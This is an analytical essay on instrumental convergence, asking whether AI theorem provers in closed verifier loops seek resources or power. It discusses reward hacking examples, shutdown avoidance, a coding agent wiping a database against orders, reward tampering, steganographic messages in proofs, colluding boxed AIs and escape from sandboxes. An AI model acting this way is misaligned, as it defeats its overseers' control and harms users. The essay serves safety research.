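# Closed verifier loops and open-world access: what mathematics AI shows about instrumental convergence

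## Instrumental convergence, verifiers and access

Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with many different final goals will tend to seek the same means, such as resources, options and continued operation. An agent wants a final goal for its own sake, and wants a means, or instrumental goal, because it helps with something else. People who worry about advanced AI rely on the claim because it would let them predict some of the behavior of systems whose final goals nobody knows. If nearly every goal gives a system reason to gather computing power and avoid shutdown, a system with a harmless goal could still be harmful.

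Some of the evidence people now cite about instrumental convergence comes from mathematics. AI systems have begun to settle famous open problems, some of them by working in a loop with a program that checks each attempt. Other AI systems have a command line, a network connection and other agents to talk to. A reader needs a fairly exact version of the thesis, and terms for how people set these systems up, before asking what success inside a checking loop implies about systems with that much freedom.

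### What Omohundro and Bostrom claimed

In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Omohundro (2007) described several "drives" that he expected in sufficiently advanced AI of any design, meaning tendencies that "will be present unless explicitly counteracted". His *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), a transcript of a 2008 presentation, illustrates the reasoning with a robot that takes whichever actions are most likely to win it chess games. The robot can't win games once it is switched off, so it will act to prevent shutdown. More space, time, energy and matter would let it play more and better chess, so it will try to get them, and its goal of winning at chess gives it no reason to care whom it hurts in the process. Omohundro expected such a robot to break into other machines and copy itself. He said the same pressure would apply however engineers built the system, and he included theorem provers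 in his list of designs.

The argument is short. Omohundro (2016) reported in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* that his nine-year-old nephew could explain the self-preservation part to friends, and that some adults in his audiences stood up, red in the face, to object.

The philosopher Bostrom (2012) gave the thesis its present name in *The Superintelligent Will*. He disliked the word "drive" because it suggests a psychological urge. People have no drive to file tax returns, even though filing them helps with almost any plan. He listed five convergent means: self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, better thinking, better technology, and resources. He argued that even a machine whose only final goal was to calculate the decimals of pi would often have reason to acquire physical resources without limit.

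In his formal statement, Bostrom infers a claim about conduct from a claim about usefulness. He writes that attaining certain things "would increase the chances of the agent's goal being realized" for a wide range of goals and situations, "implying" that those things are "likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents".

Several philosophers accept some version of the claim that certain resources are useful for many goals, but deny that agents will therefore pursue them. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow says that being a billionaire might well help him pursue his ends, but he is very unlikely to try to become one because the time it would take is worth more to him than the money. Whether something is worth pursuing depends on what it would take, the odds of failure and the alternatives. A machine whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible would undermine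 that goal by stopping to hoard resources. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) says that money would serve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare and the rule of law. He calls the claim about usefulness Goal Realization and the claim about what agents will pursue Goal Pursuit. A third claim, Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, is that agents would pursue such things to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. Arguments for existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI depend on this third claim, and he thinks the leading defences fail to establish it.

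A little decision theory shows what survives. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, models an agent moving through a tree of choices and chance events. Write $\mathcal{L}(t)$ for the set of gambles over final outcomes that the agent could bring about from point $t$ in the tree, and let $u$ be its utility function, which assigns each outcome a number according to how much the agent wants it. The value of reaching $t$ is then

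$$u(t) = \max_{l \in \mathcal{L}(t)} u(l),$$

the expected utility of the best gamble on offer there. Now suppose that $t_1$ offers everything $t_2$ offers and something more. The maximum over the larger set cannot be lower, so $u(t_1) \geq u(t_2)$ whatever the agent wants. In that situation no goal at all gives a reason to prefer having less.

Real choices seldom look like that. Ten extra computers usually come with a delay, an expense or a risk of being noticed, so neither set of gambles contains the other and the ranking depends on $u$ after all. Tarsney proves more generally that neither power nor any other convergent goal ranks all the options an agent might face. He thinks the thesis predicts more about agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. Gallow draws an agent's desires at random and finds a bias towards acts that leave less to chance, preserve the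 agent's desires and keep more choices open later, but no such bias towards survival or resources as such. Both results concern ideally rational agents whose desires could be anything, and Gallow grants that training a system for a task may make some desires much likelier than others. The results therefore bear more on the logic of the thesis than on any particular machine, but they do show where the argument is weak. It is often easy to show that a resource would be useful, but whether a system will pursue it depends on its other goals, the downsides of trying, and whether its situation offers any way to try.

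### Three kinds of verifier

A verifier is any automatic procedure that accepts, rejects or scores an output. In a closed verifier loop, a system sends its outputs only to a fixed verifier and gets back only the verdict. Three kinds of verifier matter here.

One verifier is the proof checker. Lean is a programming language in which people write mathematical statements and their proofs, and its small core, the kernel, checks whether each step is valid. Given the statement 1 + 1 = 2 and a one-word instruction to work it out, Lean accepts it; given 1 ≠ 1 and the same instruction, Lean rejects it as false. Adam Marblestone, who sits on the board of the organisation that develops Lean, explained in the magazine Asterisk that a calculator can confirm that 2 + 2 = 4, but checking a proof that the square root of two is irrational requires a formal language for chains of reasoning. Proof checking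 also suits machine learning, since a training process can generate proofs, keep the valid ones and learn from them without a human judge.

The Lean manual distinguishes whether a theorem has a valid proof from what the theorem's statement means. The checker settles only whether the proof is valid. If someone wants to prove that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes but types "some even number" by mistake, Lean will correctly accept the proof "4 = 2 + 2". Similar mismatches occur in practice. AlphaProof, DeepMind's 2024 theorem-proving system, drew on problems that a language model had translated into Lean, and Marblestone notes that the resulting proofs did not always prove the intended statements. They were still valid reasoning, so they were still good training material.

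Another kind of verifier runs tests on a program. If the program is supposed to return the largest number in a list, the verifier might give it the lists (3, 8, 5) and (2, 1) and pass it if it returns 8 and 2. Running code that nobody has read is risky, so engineers run it in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to keep the code from affecting anything outside. According to *Sandbox*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency NIST, a sandboxed program usually has restricted access to files or the network. OpenAI was already building sandboxes for model-written code when it published *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021). The designers wanted to stop generated programs from modifying the host machine, gaining lasting access to it or sending data out, and a firewall blocked every connection the experiment did not need.

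The remaining kind is a fixed scoring program, or scorer, which returns a number that the system tries to increase. For example, the problem might be to place four points in a square with sides of length 1 so that the two closest points are as far apart as possible. The scorer takes four pairs of coordinates and returns the smallest distance between any two points. Putting the points at the corners gives a score of 1, which is the highest possible for a valid arrangement.

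### Affordances, and why access comes in degrees

An affordance is something the set-up lets a system do, such as run code, edit a file, extend its running time or send a message. In a 2023 auditing framework built around affordances, Sharkey and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, define them as the resources and opportunities a system has for affecting the world, such as internet access. They hold that affordances determine which of its capabilities a system can currently use. For example, a model that can write a persuasive email can't influence anyone with it unless it has a mail account or a human reader. Sharkey and colleagues recommend auditing any proposal to change a system's affordances, much as one would audit a new system.

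An AI system can cause harm through the access it has been given without seeking resources. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) mentions a coding system that wiped a production database after its user had explicitly told it to change nothing. Whatever went wrong inside the model, it could do this damage only because someone had given it the ability to delete data.

Open-world access, at the far end of the scale, is the ability to act on things outside the task, such as the internet, additional computers, other agents and people. Sandboxes vary too much for "sandboxed" to serve as the opposite end. *SandboxEval* (2025) is a test suite for such environments that covers 51 properties, including whether code can read sensitive information, tamper with files or communicate with the outside. *Klear-CodeTest* (2025) describes a sandbox that permits C and C++ programs to make 78 kinds of request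 to the operating system, and Python programs 312, because the Python interpreter needs more of them to run.

Coding agents, which write and run software on a user's computer, vary too. *Harness Engineering* (2026) compares the source code of eleven of them. OpenAI's Codex, which has the most serious sandboxing of the group, keeps certain folders read-only even inside an area where the agent may write. Google's Gemini CLI has lighter sandboxing overall, but it removes anything that looks like a password or access token before each command runs. A leftover token can matter more than a writable folder because it may give the agent access to an account on someone else's computers.

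### Three questions to ask of any set-up

In an ideal closed loop, the outputs change nothing except the verdict. A program under test also uses memory and processor time, and it may write files. If it can write to the file that holds the tests, the loop is no longer closed, because the program can change how it is judged. Even proof checking needs some care. A Lean file can contain small programs that help construct the proof, and the manual warns that these can perform arbitrary actions when they run, so it recommends a sandbox for high-stakes checks.

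An ordinary verifier's verdict can depend on things other than what it is meant to measure. *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes a verifier that ran model-written programs against tests and failed any program that used more than 50 gigabytes of memory. The developers later found that the sandbox could crash under this arrangement and return wrong results. It also could not handle problems with more than one right answer. A correct program's verdict therefore depended partly on how much memory it used, whether the sandbox was working properly, and which right answer it printed. The known effects of these faults look like more of a nuisance than a danger. But when a verdict depends on something besides the quality of the work, a system could in principle adjust that instead of improving the work.

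*What extra resources would improve the verdict?* Extra resources can raise the chance of producing a better output without changing the verdict on a finished one. A thousand more processors will not make an invalid proof valid, but they will allow many more attempts at finding a valid one. Bostrom gives a reason to doubt that the demand for resources ever fully stops. An agent that has made exactly the 32 paperclips it aimed for could spend further resources on checking the count repeatedly, as long as nothing better competes for its effort. People differ on how far this applies once a proof checker has accepted a proof. Even a system that would benefit from more processors may have no available action that would get it any.

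### Gaming the evaluator and gathering resources

Evaluator gaming means getting a good verdict without doing what the verdict is meant to measure. When the verdict steers training or search, researchers call this reward hacking. Resource acquisition means gaining computing power, access, credentials, money or helpers beyond what the task provided. Discussions of AI risk often mention the two together, but either can happen without the other.

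In the example of four points in a square, if the programmer forgot to make the scorer check that the points lie inside the square, a system could submit the corners of a square a thousand units wide and score 1,000, where the true maximum is 1. This would be a pure case of gaming, and it would require no extra computer, password or network. Trained systems have done comparable things. Thorstad describes an agent that was rewarded for having few unwatered tomatoes visible and learned to put a bucket over its head. Another agent was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one, but its reward depended on the height of the top of the red block, and it learned to stand the red block on end.

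If the scorer is repaired and the task asks for forty points instead of four, finding a good arrangement takes a long search. A system with access to its user's cloud account could rent twenty machines without permission, search for a week and return an excellent arrangement with every point inside the square. The score would be accurate, but the system would have spent somebody's money and taken control of computers that nobody assigned to it. Omohundro's talk describes both possibilities for a chess robot. It might increment the internal register that counts its wins and stop playing chess, or it might take over other machines in order to play more.

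The two problems need different remedies. A better scorer prevents the oversized-square trick, but the system can then raise its score only by legitimate searching, which extra computers help with. Cutting the network connection keeps the twenty machines out of reach but doesn't fix a scorer with a missing check. The two problems can also occur together, as when a system obtains a credential to edit the program that grades it.

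People disagree about whether AI's success in mathematics tells us anything about the risk that Omohundro and Bostrom described. In 2026 an internal OpenAI model settled the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, as reported in Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes an unreleased model that improved a long-standing bound concerning the zeros of the Riemann zeta function. Some people think such results count against the risk, since they suggest that a system can be superb at reaching a hard goal while seeking nothing beyond a verdict. Others reply that a system with no way to seek anything else would look the same whatever its tendencies, and that a capable enough one would find ways to act outside the loop that its designers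 had missed. Still others would look at what a system can reach and how long it keeps trying after something blocks it, rather than at its mathematical ability.

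## The case that a closed loop leaves nothing to gain from seeking resources

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, imagined an agent that is told to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, and might rationally turn the whole planet, people included, into computing hardware to do it. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) retell the story in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* before asking when an agent would have reason to seek power. One reply to Minsky is that his agent does its damage through its access to the planet, which a system doesn't need in order to find proofs. If a system can only send proofs to a checker, it can't seize computers, whatever its goal.

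Turner illustrates the general point with a thought experiment in which a powerful AI lives in one half of the universe, people live in the other, and after the start neither half can affect the other. The AI may have terrible goals, and it may gather every resource in its own half, but it has no reason to seek power over people because nothing it could do would get it any. For a system in a closed verifier loop, the AI's half of the universe contains only unfinished proofs.

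### Yudkowsky's provability oracle

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the AI safety research group MIRI and is very worried about AI, wrote a careful informal version of this argument. It is a dialogue called *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle*, published on Arbital, a website of explanatory articles. Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory is the standard list of axioms from which mathematicians can derive nearly all ordinary mathematics. *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (Sarma and Hay, 2017) distinguishes two meanings of "oracle": a module that answers queries on some narrow subject, and a superintelligent system that only answers questions. The dialogue starts with a superintelligent oracle and ends with one that is also very narrow.

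Alice proposes an AI that only answers questions. Bob objects that its safety depends on how well she can give it the goal of doing nothing else, which is hard to specify. So Alice restricts what the AI can do instead of relying on its goals. She puts the computer in a sealed chamber on the Moon, with no robot arms and a single radio link for sending answers. Bob points out that the radio waves depend on electrons moving through transistors, and that a system much smarter than its designers might find a use for that. Alice responds by running the AI inside three layers of simulation and telling it nothing about its hardware, so that it can't work out how anything it controls affects the radio.

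Bob next objects that the AI could manipulate the person reading its answers. Alice says she won't tell it about humans, but Bob thinks it could deduce a great deal from its own code. Alice then limits each answer to a few bits, which leaves little room for persuasion however much the AI has deduced. When Bob notes that the AI could still send information by choosing when to reply, she controls the timing too.

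A few bits can do harm if the question is important enough. Alice wants to ask an AI which of two policies would do more to get the world out of danger from AI, and she thinks people could trust the answer because this AI can't coordinate with future ones. Bob thinks it can, in which case it might pick whichever answer makes a hostile AI more likely later, and nobody could tell.

Alice's last design requires no trust. The AI writes proofs of theorems that people chose in advance, and the proofs go into a verifier that outputs 0 or 1. Thermite then destroys the verifier. Nobody reads the proof, so the AI can't hide a message in it, and it can't get a 1 by lying because the verifier checks every step. Bob agrees that "this complete system might actually work", but adds that it is now useless.

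His concession applies only to the complete set of restrictions. Arbital concludes that people overestimate the safety they get from restricting an AI, and that by the time they have restricted it enough, they often have no obvious use for it.

### Is the oracle useless?

Alice suggests asking whether the Riemann hypothesis is provable, and Bob asks how that is going to save the world. He agrees that the box would help mathematicians. If people had always had one, he says, some fields would be decades ahead, but his and his colleagues' mathematical work on AI would be ahead by a week or a month. Most of their work is thinking up theorems, and they seldom know exactly which theorem they want. By "useless" he means that the box would do little to protect the world from dangerous AI.

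AI has since produced Alice's example, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. A mathematician at Anthropic released it in November 2026, having found it with the company's Claude model, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). This shows that machines can prove theorems this hard, which Bob never doubted, since he assumes the AI in the box is vastly smarter than people. Evidence that proofs on demand help to make AI safe would weaken his charge, but a proof in number theory is not evidence of that. Even some defenders of proof-based safety share his view of where the difficulty lies. *Why theorems?*, which defends looking for theorems about AI safety, concedes that formulating the right theorem is probably harder than proving it. In the discussion of *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, one contributor doubts that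 even pointing people at the parts of the problem that matter is feasible.

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of AI alignment, has a better reply to Bob. After AlphaProof's success in 2024, she argued that building AI proof assistants is a good way to reduce AI risk. Good enough assistants would greatly speed up agent foundations, the mathematical study of what agents are and how they reason, which might make the difference between success and failure. She considers this a relatively safe way to use AI progress for alignment, and one that helps more as AI gets more dangerous. Like Bob, she thinks much of the work is looking for the right formalization, but she regards getting proofs as an essential part of the same cycle. Her point seems to undercut Bob's estimate of a week or a month, because a researcher who can learn in an afternoon whether a definition has the consequences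 she hoped for can try many more definitions in a year.

Kosoy was imagining a project that keeps its methods secret and uses them for nothing else, and she said she was not endorsing such work at DeepMind. Someone replied that the research might shorten the time to dangerous AI, because developers could use the same techniques to make general models reason better. They also thought the work might need so much computing power that only a large company could do it. AlphaProof's computing needs support this second point to some extent. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) reports that its main training took about 80,000 TPU-days (one TPU-day is a day's use of one of Google's AI chips), and that translating its practice problems into Lean took about 100,000 more. So building a proof assistant could add to the danger even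 if the assistant itself is safe.

Another possible use is proving that machines and software are safe. In *Provably safe systems* (2023), the physicist Max Tegmark and Omohundro argue that people can check a proof exactly, whether or not they trust the AI that wrote it. A single bit would often be enough for this, since an engineer who wants to know that a program never leaks a password needs to know only that a valid proof exists. *Mathematics for Safe AI*, from the British research funding agency ARIA, holds that testing will not be reliable enough to certify advanced AI and that proof is a neglected alternative. But the agency also wants mathematical models that capture the physical and social conditions of human flourishing, and people would need something like those models before they could state the theorem they wanted. Alice's box would be quite useful for software with a clear specification.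 As applied to making advanced AI safe, Bob's objection is somewhat weaker than before, mainly because of Kosoy's argument, but it still looks more right than wrong.

### Proof search as a decision process

A formal version of the argument replaces the sealed chamber with a Markov decision process, a model of step-by-step choice. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for which state follows when an agent takes an action, and a reward for each state or step.

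In AlphaProof's search, a state consists of the facts available so far and the goals still to prove. An action is a tactic, a short command that advances a Lean proof. Lean runs the tactic and returns the new state, and the attempt ends when the proof is complete or the computing budget runs out. Each tactic earns a reward of −1, so shorter proofs score higher. When a tactic splits a goal into several that all need proofs, Hubert and colleagues score the state by its longest branch, which encourages splits into parts of similar difficulty. *NanoProof* (2026) describes an open prover whose search closely follows this design.

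*Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) uses an even simpler model. A state is the text of the proof so far, and an action adds one tactic to the end. Lean's feedback affects the reward but not how the text changes. Since the text only grows, each state can be reached in only one way, so the states form a tree.

Suppose the theorem is that $n(n+1)$ is even for every whole number $n$, and the system has a budget of three steps. To keep the tree small, suppose it considers only these moves:

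- It can split the problem into the cases where $n$ is even and where $n$ is odd. Each case then takes one step, because either $n$ or $n+1$ is even. The system can do the even case and then the odd, or the odd and then the even, and either order completes a proof. Or it can finish the even case and waste its last step. That makes three end states, two of them proofs.
- It can multiply out to get $n^2+n$. If it then splits into cases, it has one step left and can finish only one of them. There are two end states, and neither is a proof.
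- It can stop at once, which is a single end state with no proof.

The checker gives 1 to the two complete proofs and 0 to the other four end states, so the best first step is to split into cases.

### What Turner and colleagues prove

Turner and colleagues define an agent's power in a state as its average ability to get what it might want from there. Write $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ for the highest total reward obtainable from state $s$ when the reward function is $R$, with rewards one step later counting only $\gamma$ times as much, where $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1. Then

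$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R}\!\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right],$$

where $\mathbb{E}_R$ is an average over the reward functions the agent might have. The formula subtracts $R(s)$ because the agent has no control over the state it is already in, and the fraction in front keeps the total from growing without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

Their main results compare actions by counting the reward functions that make each one optimal. Suppose two actions lead to separate parts of the environment, and the futures available after the first include a copy of those available after the second, once some states are relabelled. Then, of all the ways to shuffle a reward function's values among the states, at least as many make the first action optimal as make the second optimal. A related result is that agents that maximise their long-run average reward tend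 not to end up in any given state that they would then stay in forever. Modellers usually represent shutdown as such a state, so for most shufflings the optimal agent avoids it.

The proofs assume finitely many states, an agent that can see which state it is in, and an exactly optimal policy. They also count every shuffling equally, although Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to choose a good reward function. The paper conjectures, but does not prove, the claim closest to Minsky's story, that optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. A sequel by Turner and Tadepalli, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), drops the optimality requirement. It covers any decision-maker whose choice someone can redirect by changing a setting such as its goal, but not one that picks the same option regardless. Turner now considers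 the earlier focus on optimal policies a misleading way to think about alignment.

The toy example has six end states, so six different values can be assigned to them in 720 ways. For the last column below, each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, and $\gamma$ is so close to 1 that only the end state matters. POWER is then the expected value of the best reachable end state.

| First step | End states within reach | Complete proofs among them | Shufflings that make it the best first step | POWER afterwards |
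|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split into cases | 3 | 2 | 360 | 3/4 |
| Multiply out | 2 | 0 | 240 | 2/3 |
| Stop | 1 | 0 | 120 | 1/2 |

The theorem holds here, and splitting into cases gives the system more POWER, but only in the sense that more ways of finishing a short text remain open. None of the six end states contains another computer or a password. Even the tendency to keep more endings open depends on the tree branching unevenly. If every unfinished proof allowed the same number of next moves, any two with the same number of steps left would have equally many end states and equal POWER, so the theorem would imply no tendency towards either.

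The checker's reward is also not a random shuffling. If the only proof required multiplying out, an optimal system would do so and give up the extra options. AlphaProof's reward even favours finishing early, since each tactic beyond the shortest proof subtracts another point.

Thorstad's objection to the theorem fits this case well. He replaces the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep. An agent can enter Dreamland but never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that most shufflings favour going there. Thorstad argues that either developers have an easy fix for agents that resist shutdown, or counting states is a poor way to predict what an agent will do. A tree of unfinished proofs resembles Dreamland because it has an enormous number of states that affect nothing outside it.

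None of this shows that a real theorem prover is harmless. The modeller chooses what the tree includes, and a tree that contains only proofs has no branch in which the system takes over a computer. The formal argument shows that if the model is accurate, seeking power amounts to keeping proof branches open, but whether it is accurate depends on the actual set-up.

### Five conditions, and what breaks without them

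The full argument needs all of the following:

- a sound checker, which accepts only valid proofs and which a proof cannot affect in any other way
- a fixed budget of time and computing power, which nothing the system does can extend
- no model of the outside, meaning that the system knows nothing about computers, people or the physical world
- one bit of output, at a set time
- a preset theorem, which people choose before the system starts

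If the checker accepts some invalid proofs, a system can earn a 1 by finding the checker's mistakes. This is evaluator gaming, and by itself it produces a false theorem but doesn't give the system more computers. A more serious fault would let a submitted proof run commands on the machine that checks it. The end states would then include changes to that machine, so the proof tree would no longer be a complete model. DeepMind ran every proof AlphaProof found through the standard Lean program again and checked that it relied only on Lean's three usual axioms. This protects against faults in the search software, but not against a bug in Lean's kernel.

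Extra computing power helps in finding proofs. On a set of past problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, Hubert and colleagues report that AlphaProof solved 33.2% with an average of two TPU minutes per problem, 43.7% with twelve TPU hours, and 58.3% with 500 TPU days, which it spent largely on training itself on variants of each problem. But a closed system has no move that would get it more computing power. If the toy example included such a move, say a request for seven more steps, multiplying out would no longer be a dead end. Nearly every state would have more futures after the request than before it, and both the theorem and common sense would support asking.

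AlphaProof's training had a loose connection of this kind. The program that assigned problems raised the budget for a problem each time the system failed at it, up to a cap, so failure brought more computing power. DeepMind discarded the failed attempts instead of training the network on them, so the training didn't directly encourage the network to fail on purpose. With a different training rule, the same arrangement might have encouraged it to.

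A separate argument relies on the system's ignorance of the outside world. In an online discussion among people who work on AI safety, one side argued that an agent that thinks only about mathematics won't take over the world because it need not know that the world exists. They said that nobody can deduce the physical world from the axioms of arithmetic, and that developers could train the system without human data. The other side replied that the system would not need to know much about people to escape. It runs on a computer, people can't secure computers even against each other, and it might break out of its own software and reach a developer's machine when the developer logs in to fix something. The first side claimed only that a somewhat superhuman proof assistant, trained on carefully cleaned data, would be safer than a general AI that knows about computers and humans. They did not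 think that a much more intelligent system would necessarily stay contained.

Few developers would accept that limitation. The defender thought that even a training set of mathematics and programs would need cleaning, because variable names can reveal facts about the world. AlphaProof's network first learned from about 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of public code and mathematical text, which must contain a great deal about computers and the people who use them. Yudkowsky also remarks in *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions* that really good theorem proving is "a hair's breadth away" from fully general AI. If he is right, the strongest provers will be the least likely to be ignorant of the world. The recent mathematical results from Anthropic and OpenAI fit his view better than the defender's, because both companies build general-purpose models.

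People usually want to read the proof, which means giving up the one-bit limit. A valid proof can still contain a message, because the system chooses among many ways to prove the same thing. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, tried to get around this in 2010 in *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?*. He imagined a hostile genie in a bottle with a filter that reports, after exactly ten minutes, only whether the genie has supplied a valid proof. The owner frees a genie that succeeds, destroys one that fails, and summons a new one for each question. The owner asks for a proof one symbol long, then two, and so on until some genie succeeds. The owner then asks for a proof of that length that begins with 0, or with 1, and extends the beginning one symbol at a time. This eventually gives the owner the whole proof without letting any genie choose it. A more efficient version would take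 about 80 questions for a proof of length one trillion.

The scheme fails if the genies can anticipate one another. A genie that expects the others to do the same, and cares enough about the result, might withhold an innocent proof and accept destruction so that the questions lead to a proof containing a message. After readers raised this, Christiano added a note that the scheme "doesn't work at all". Bob makes the same assumption about coordination in Yudkowsky's dialogue. So a one-bit answer may be safe on its own but less safe as part of a long series.

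Provers already do something like choosing their own theorems. *Bourbaki* (2025) describes a system that sets itself intermediate conjectures while searching for a proof of a theorem that people supplied. If it proves them and uses them only inside a proof that nobody reads, nothing new leaves the loop. Alice asks whether the box could also suggest theorems to people, which would leave the loop. One example is a framework for building AI, together with a proof about how it behaves. This would address Bob's complaint that thinking up the theorems is most of the work.

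It would also worry him a great deal. Even if the theorem is true and the proof valid, the design might contain some trick of decision theory that lets the system take control once people build the design. Bob says he and his colleagues have already found several candidates, including forms of blackmail. The checker can confirm a theorem about a design, but not that the design is a good one to build. The system would gain influence over future AI by choosing what to propose, and it wouldn't need a network connection because people would carry its ideas out of the box.

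## The case that no loop is closed to a capable enough system

Anyone who builds a design that came out of Alice's box opens the loop themselves. People who are more pessimistic about closed loops think a capable enough system could open it without human help. The proof search and the checker both run on computers, and such a system might find a way to influence either. On this view, a loop is closed only to systems below some level of ability, and nobody knows what that level is.

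### The Riemann hypothesis scenario

The standard illustration is Minsky's agent, which turns the planet into computing hardware to prove the Riemann hypothesis. In Bostrom's version, from his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the machine converts the whole solar system into "computronium", meaning matter arranged to do as much computing as possible, as the newsletter Understanding AI retold it in November 2026. Mathematics suits the story because a proof hurts nobody, and the instruction to find one contains nothing about planets or people. In a passage that Gallow quotes, Bostrom says of a similar machine that people might be a threat to it and are certainly physical resources.

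The story needs all of these premises:

1. The system wants the theorem proved. A program that merely produces likely next steps in a proof need not want anything.
2. Nothing else it wants matters enough to hold it back.
3. More computing power would improve its chances by a worthwhile amount.
4. It knows that computers and people exist, and it can work out how to get control of hardware.
5. Some action open to it, perhaps through a flaw its designers missed, leads to that control.
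6. The attempt looks better to it than getting on with the mathematics, once it allows for the risk of failure.

Greater ability makes a system more likely to know enough about the world, find a flaw and defeat the people who try to stop it. Greater ability has no obvious bearing on the system's goals, and it may undermine the premise about computing power, since a more capable system needs less hardware to prove the same theorem.

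### Why every loop has a physical side

The general argument starts from the fact that every loop runs on physical hardware. Any search takes computing time, so a longer run or a second computer would usually help. Any verdict is stored in memory, and anyone who can change that memory can make it record an invalid proof as valid. A fixed budget can be changed in the same way, because the limit on the number of steps is also a number that a program stores in memory and checks.

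All of this is true of every computer, but a particular system may still be unable to reach the chip with the outputs it has. A prover that can only send text to Lean would need a text that makes Lean, or the machine running it, malfunction. Such a text may not exist, in which case no prover could find one, however intelligent. Defenders of the argument can reply that large programs nearly always contain flaws, and that their programmers are poor judges of how many remain.

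That reply is reasonable, but it leaves open how capable a system must be. If "capable enough" just means "able to get out", the claim is true by definition and is no use to an engineer. A useful version would need an estimate of what it would take to break a given checker on a given machine.

### Agents that intervene in their own reward

The Minsky story gives a system a reason to want more hardware, and *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) describes a reason to interfere with the verdict itself. The paper considers an idealised agent that learns its goal from what it observes, as in reinforcement learning, where developers train a system by rewarding it. People send a large reward when something about the world satisfies them, and leave the agent to work out what that was. It may conclude that they were satisfied by the sending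 of the reward. No observation can refute this, because the reward has always come together with what it was meant to indicate. An agent that takes the idea seriously has a reason to interfere with how its reward arrives.

For a theorem prover, the reward might be a 1 that appears in memory whenever Lean accepts a proof. The agent can suppose that valid proofs are what count, or that a 1 in memory is what counts, and its training has never separated the two. Suppose it has a 10% chance of finding a proof honestly, and that tampering with the memory would use up enough time to cut this to 9%. Let $p$ be the probability it gives to the idea that only the 1 matters. Tampering while continuing to search then has an expected reward of

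$$p + (1-p)\times 0.09,$$

which is greater than 0.10 whenever $p$ is above about 0.011. So an agent that was 98% sure that real proofs are what count would tamper anyway.

Cohen and colleagues draw their conclusion, in the words of the published abstract, "given a few assumptions". The conclusion would fail, or need another argument, without any of the following:

- **The agent plans to obtain reward.** If developers reward a network during training and then run it with no reward at all, it may have learned only good habits of proof. It would then have no open question about what the reward means.
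- **It thinks of the idea that only the reward matters.** It can't do this unless it has some notion that rewards have physical causes.
- **It has no strong bias towards the intended meaning.** In the example, an agent that gave the other reading less than a 1% chance would leave the memory alone.
- **Tampering doesn't take too much away from honest work.** If it used up the whole budget, $p$ would have to exceed 10%.
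- **Its actions are varied enough to reach the reward.** *Can Reinforcement Learning Agents Learn to Game The System?*, a summary of the paper on the site Towards AI, says an assumption of this kind fails for an AI limited to restricted actions, and that internet access could open up many complex ones.
- **It can beat the people who would stop it, if winning is possible.** The same summary says this would be no easier for people than beating AlphaGo at Go. But Go starts both players roughly level, whereas people start with control of the power supply.

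A closed verifier loop is mainly meant to make the assumption about varied actions false, so the argument doesn't show that an agent will get out of one. It does explain why an agent might use any opening it found.

In an article in The Decoder, Cohen and Hutter went further and said that a sufficiently advanced agent of this type would probably be incompatible with human survival. That is a big step from one forged verdict, and it seems to require an agent that cares about a long stream of future rewards and so has a lasting reason to keep people away from the memory. A prover that gets one verdict at a set time would have much less to guard afterwards. The paper itself discusses several proposed remedies, along with the main concerns it raises about each. The remedies include agents that care only about the near future, agents that imitate people, and agents that pick at random among fairly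 good actions instead of taking the best.

Minsky's agent has the goal of proving the theorem, so a forged 1 is worthless to it. This agent's goal is the 1 itself, and once it can forge one, it has little use for a planet of hardware that searches for proofs.

### Yudkowsky on the November 2026 proof

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, collected reactions to the Riemann proof in November 2026, including Yudkowsky's. Yudkowsky said that over three decades people had named this one result in advance as the early warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. He thought the methods should generalise to "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test", including, unfortunately, making AI better at making AI. He compared the news to a private company's announcement that it had produced a million tons of 15% enriched uranium. Weapons need about 90%, so the material isn't immediately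 deadly, but the process that made it might enrich uranium further, possibly very soon.

Yudkowsky's reasons for expecting this are fairly easy to see. Where a reliable test exists, developers can have a system make a huge number of attempts and train it on the ones that pass. Parts of AI research have such tests. For example, researchers can measure whether a new training method lowers a model's error on text it hasn't seen. But that kind of test can take days of computing, and there is no definite test for some things researchers would like to know, such as whether a model is honest. Yudkowsky's claim is more convincing for making AI stronger than for making it safer, which is presumably part of what worries him.

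Understanding AI allows that Yudkowsky may be right, but also suggests that the skill might not extend far beyond mathematics and coding. Models could then solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. The example is a weak objection to Yudkowsky, because no program can check whether a wedding went well. The newsletter also notes that the proof resembles the mathematical work used to improve AI models.

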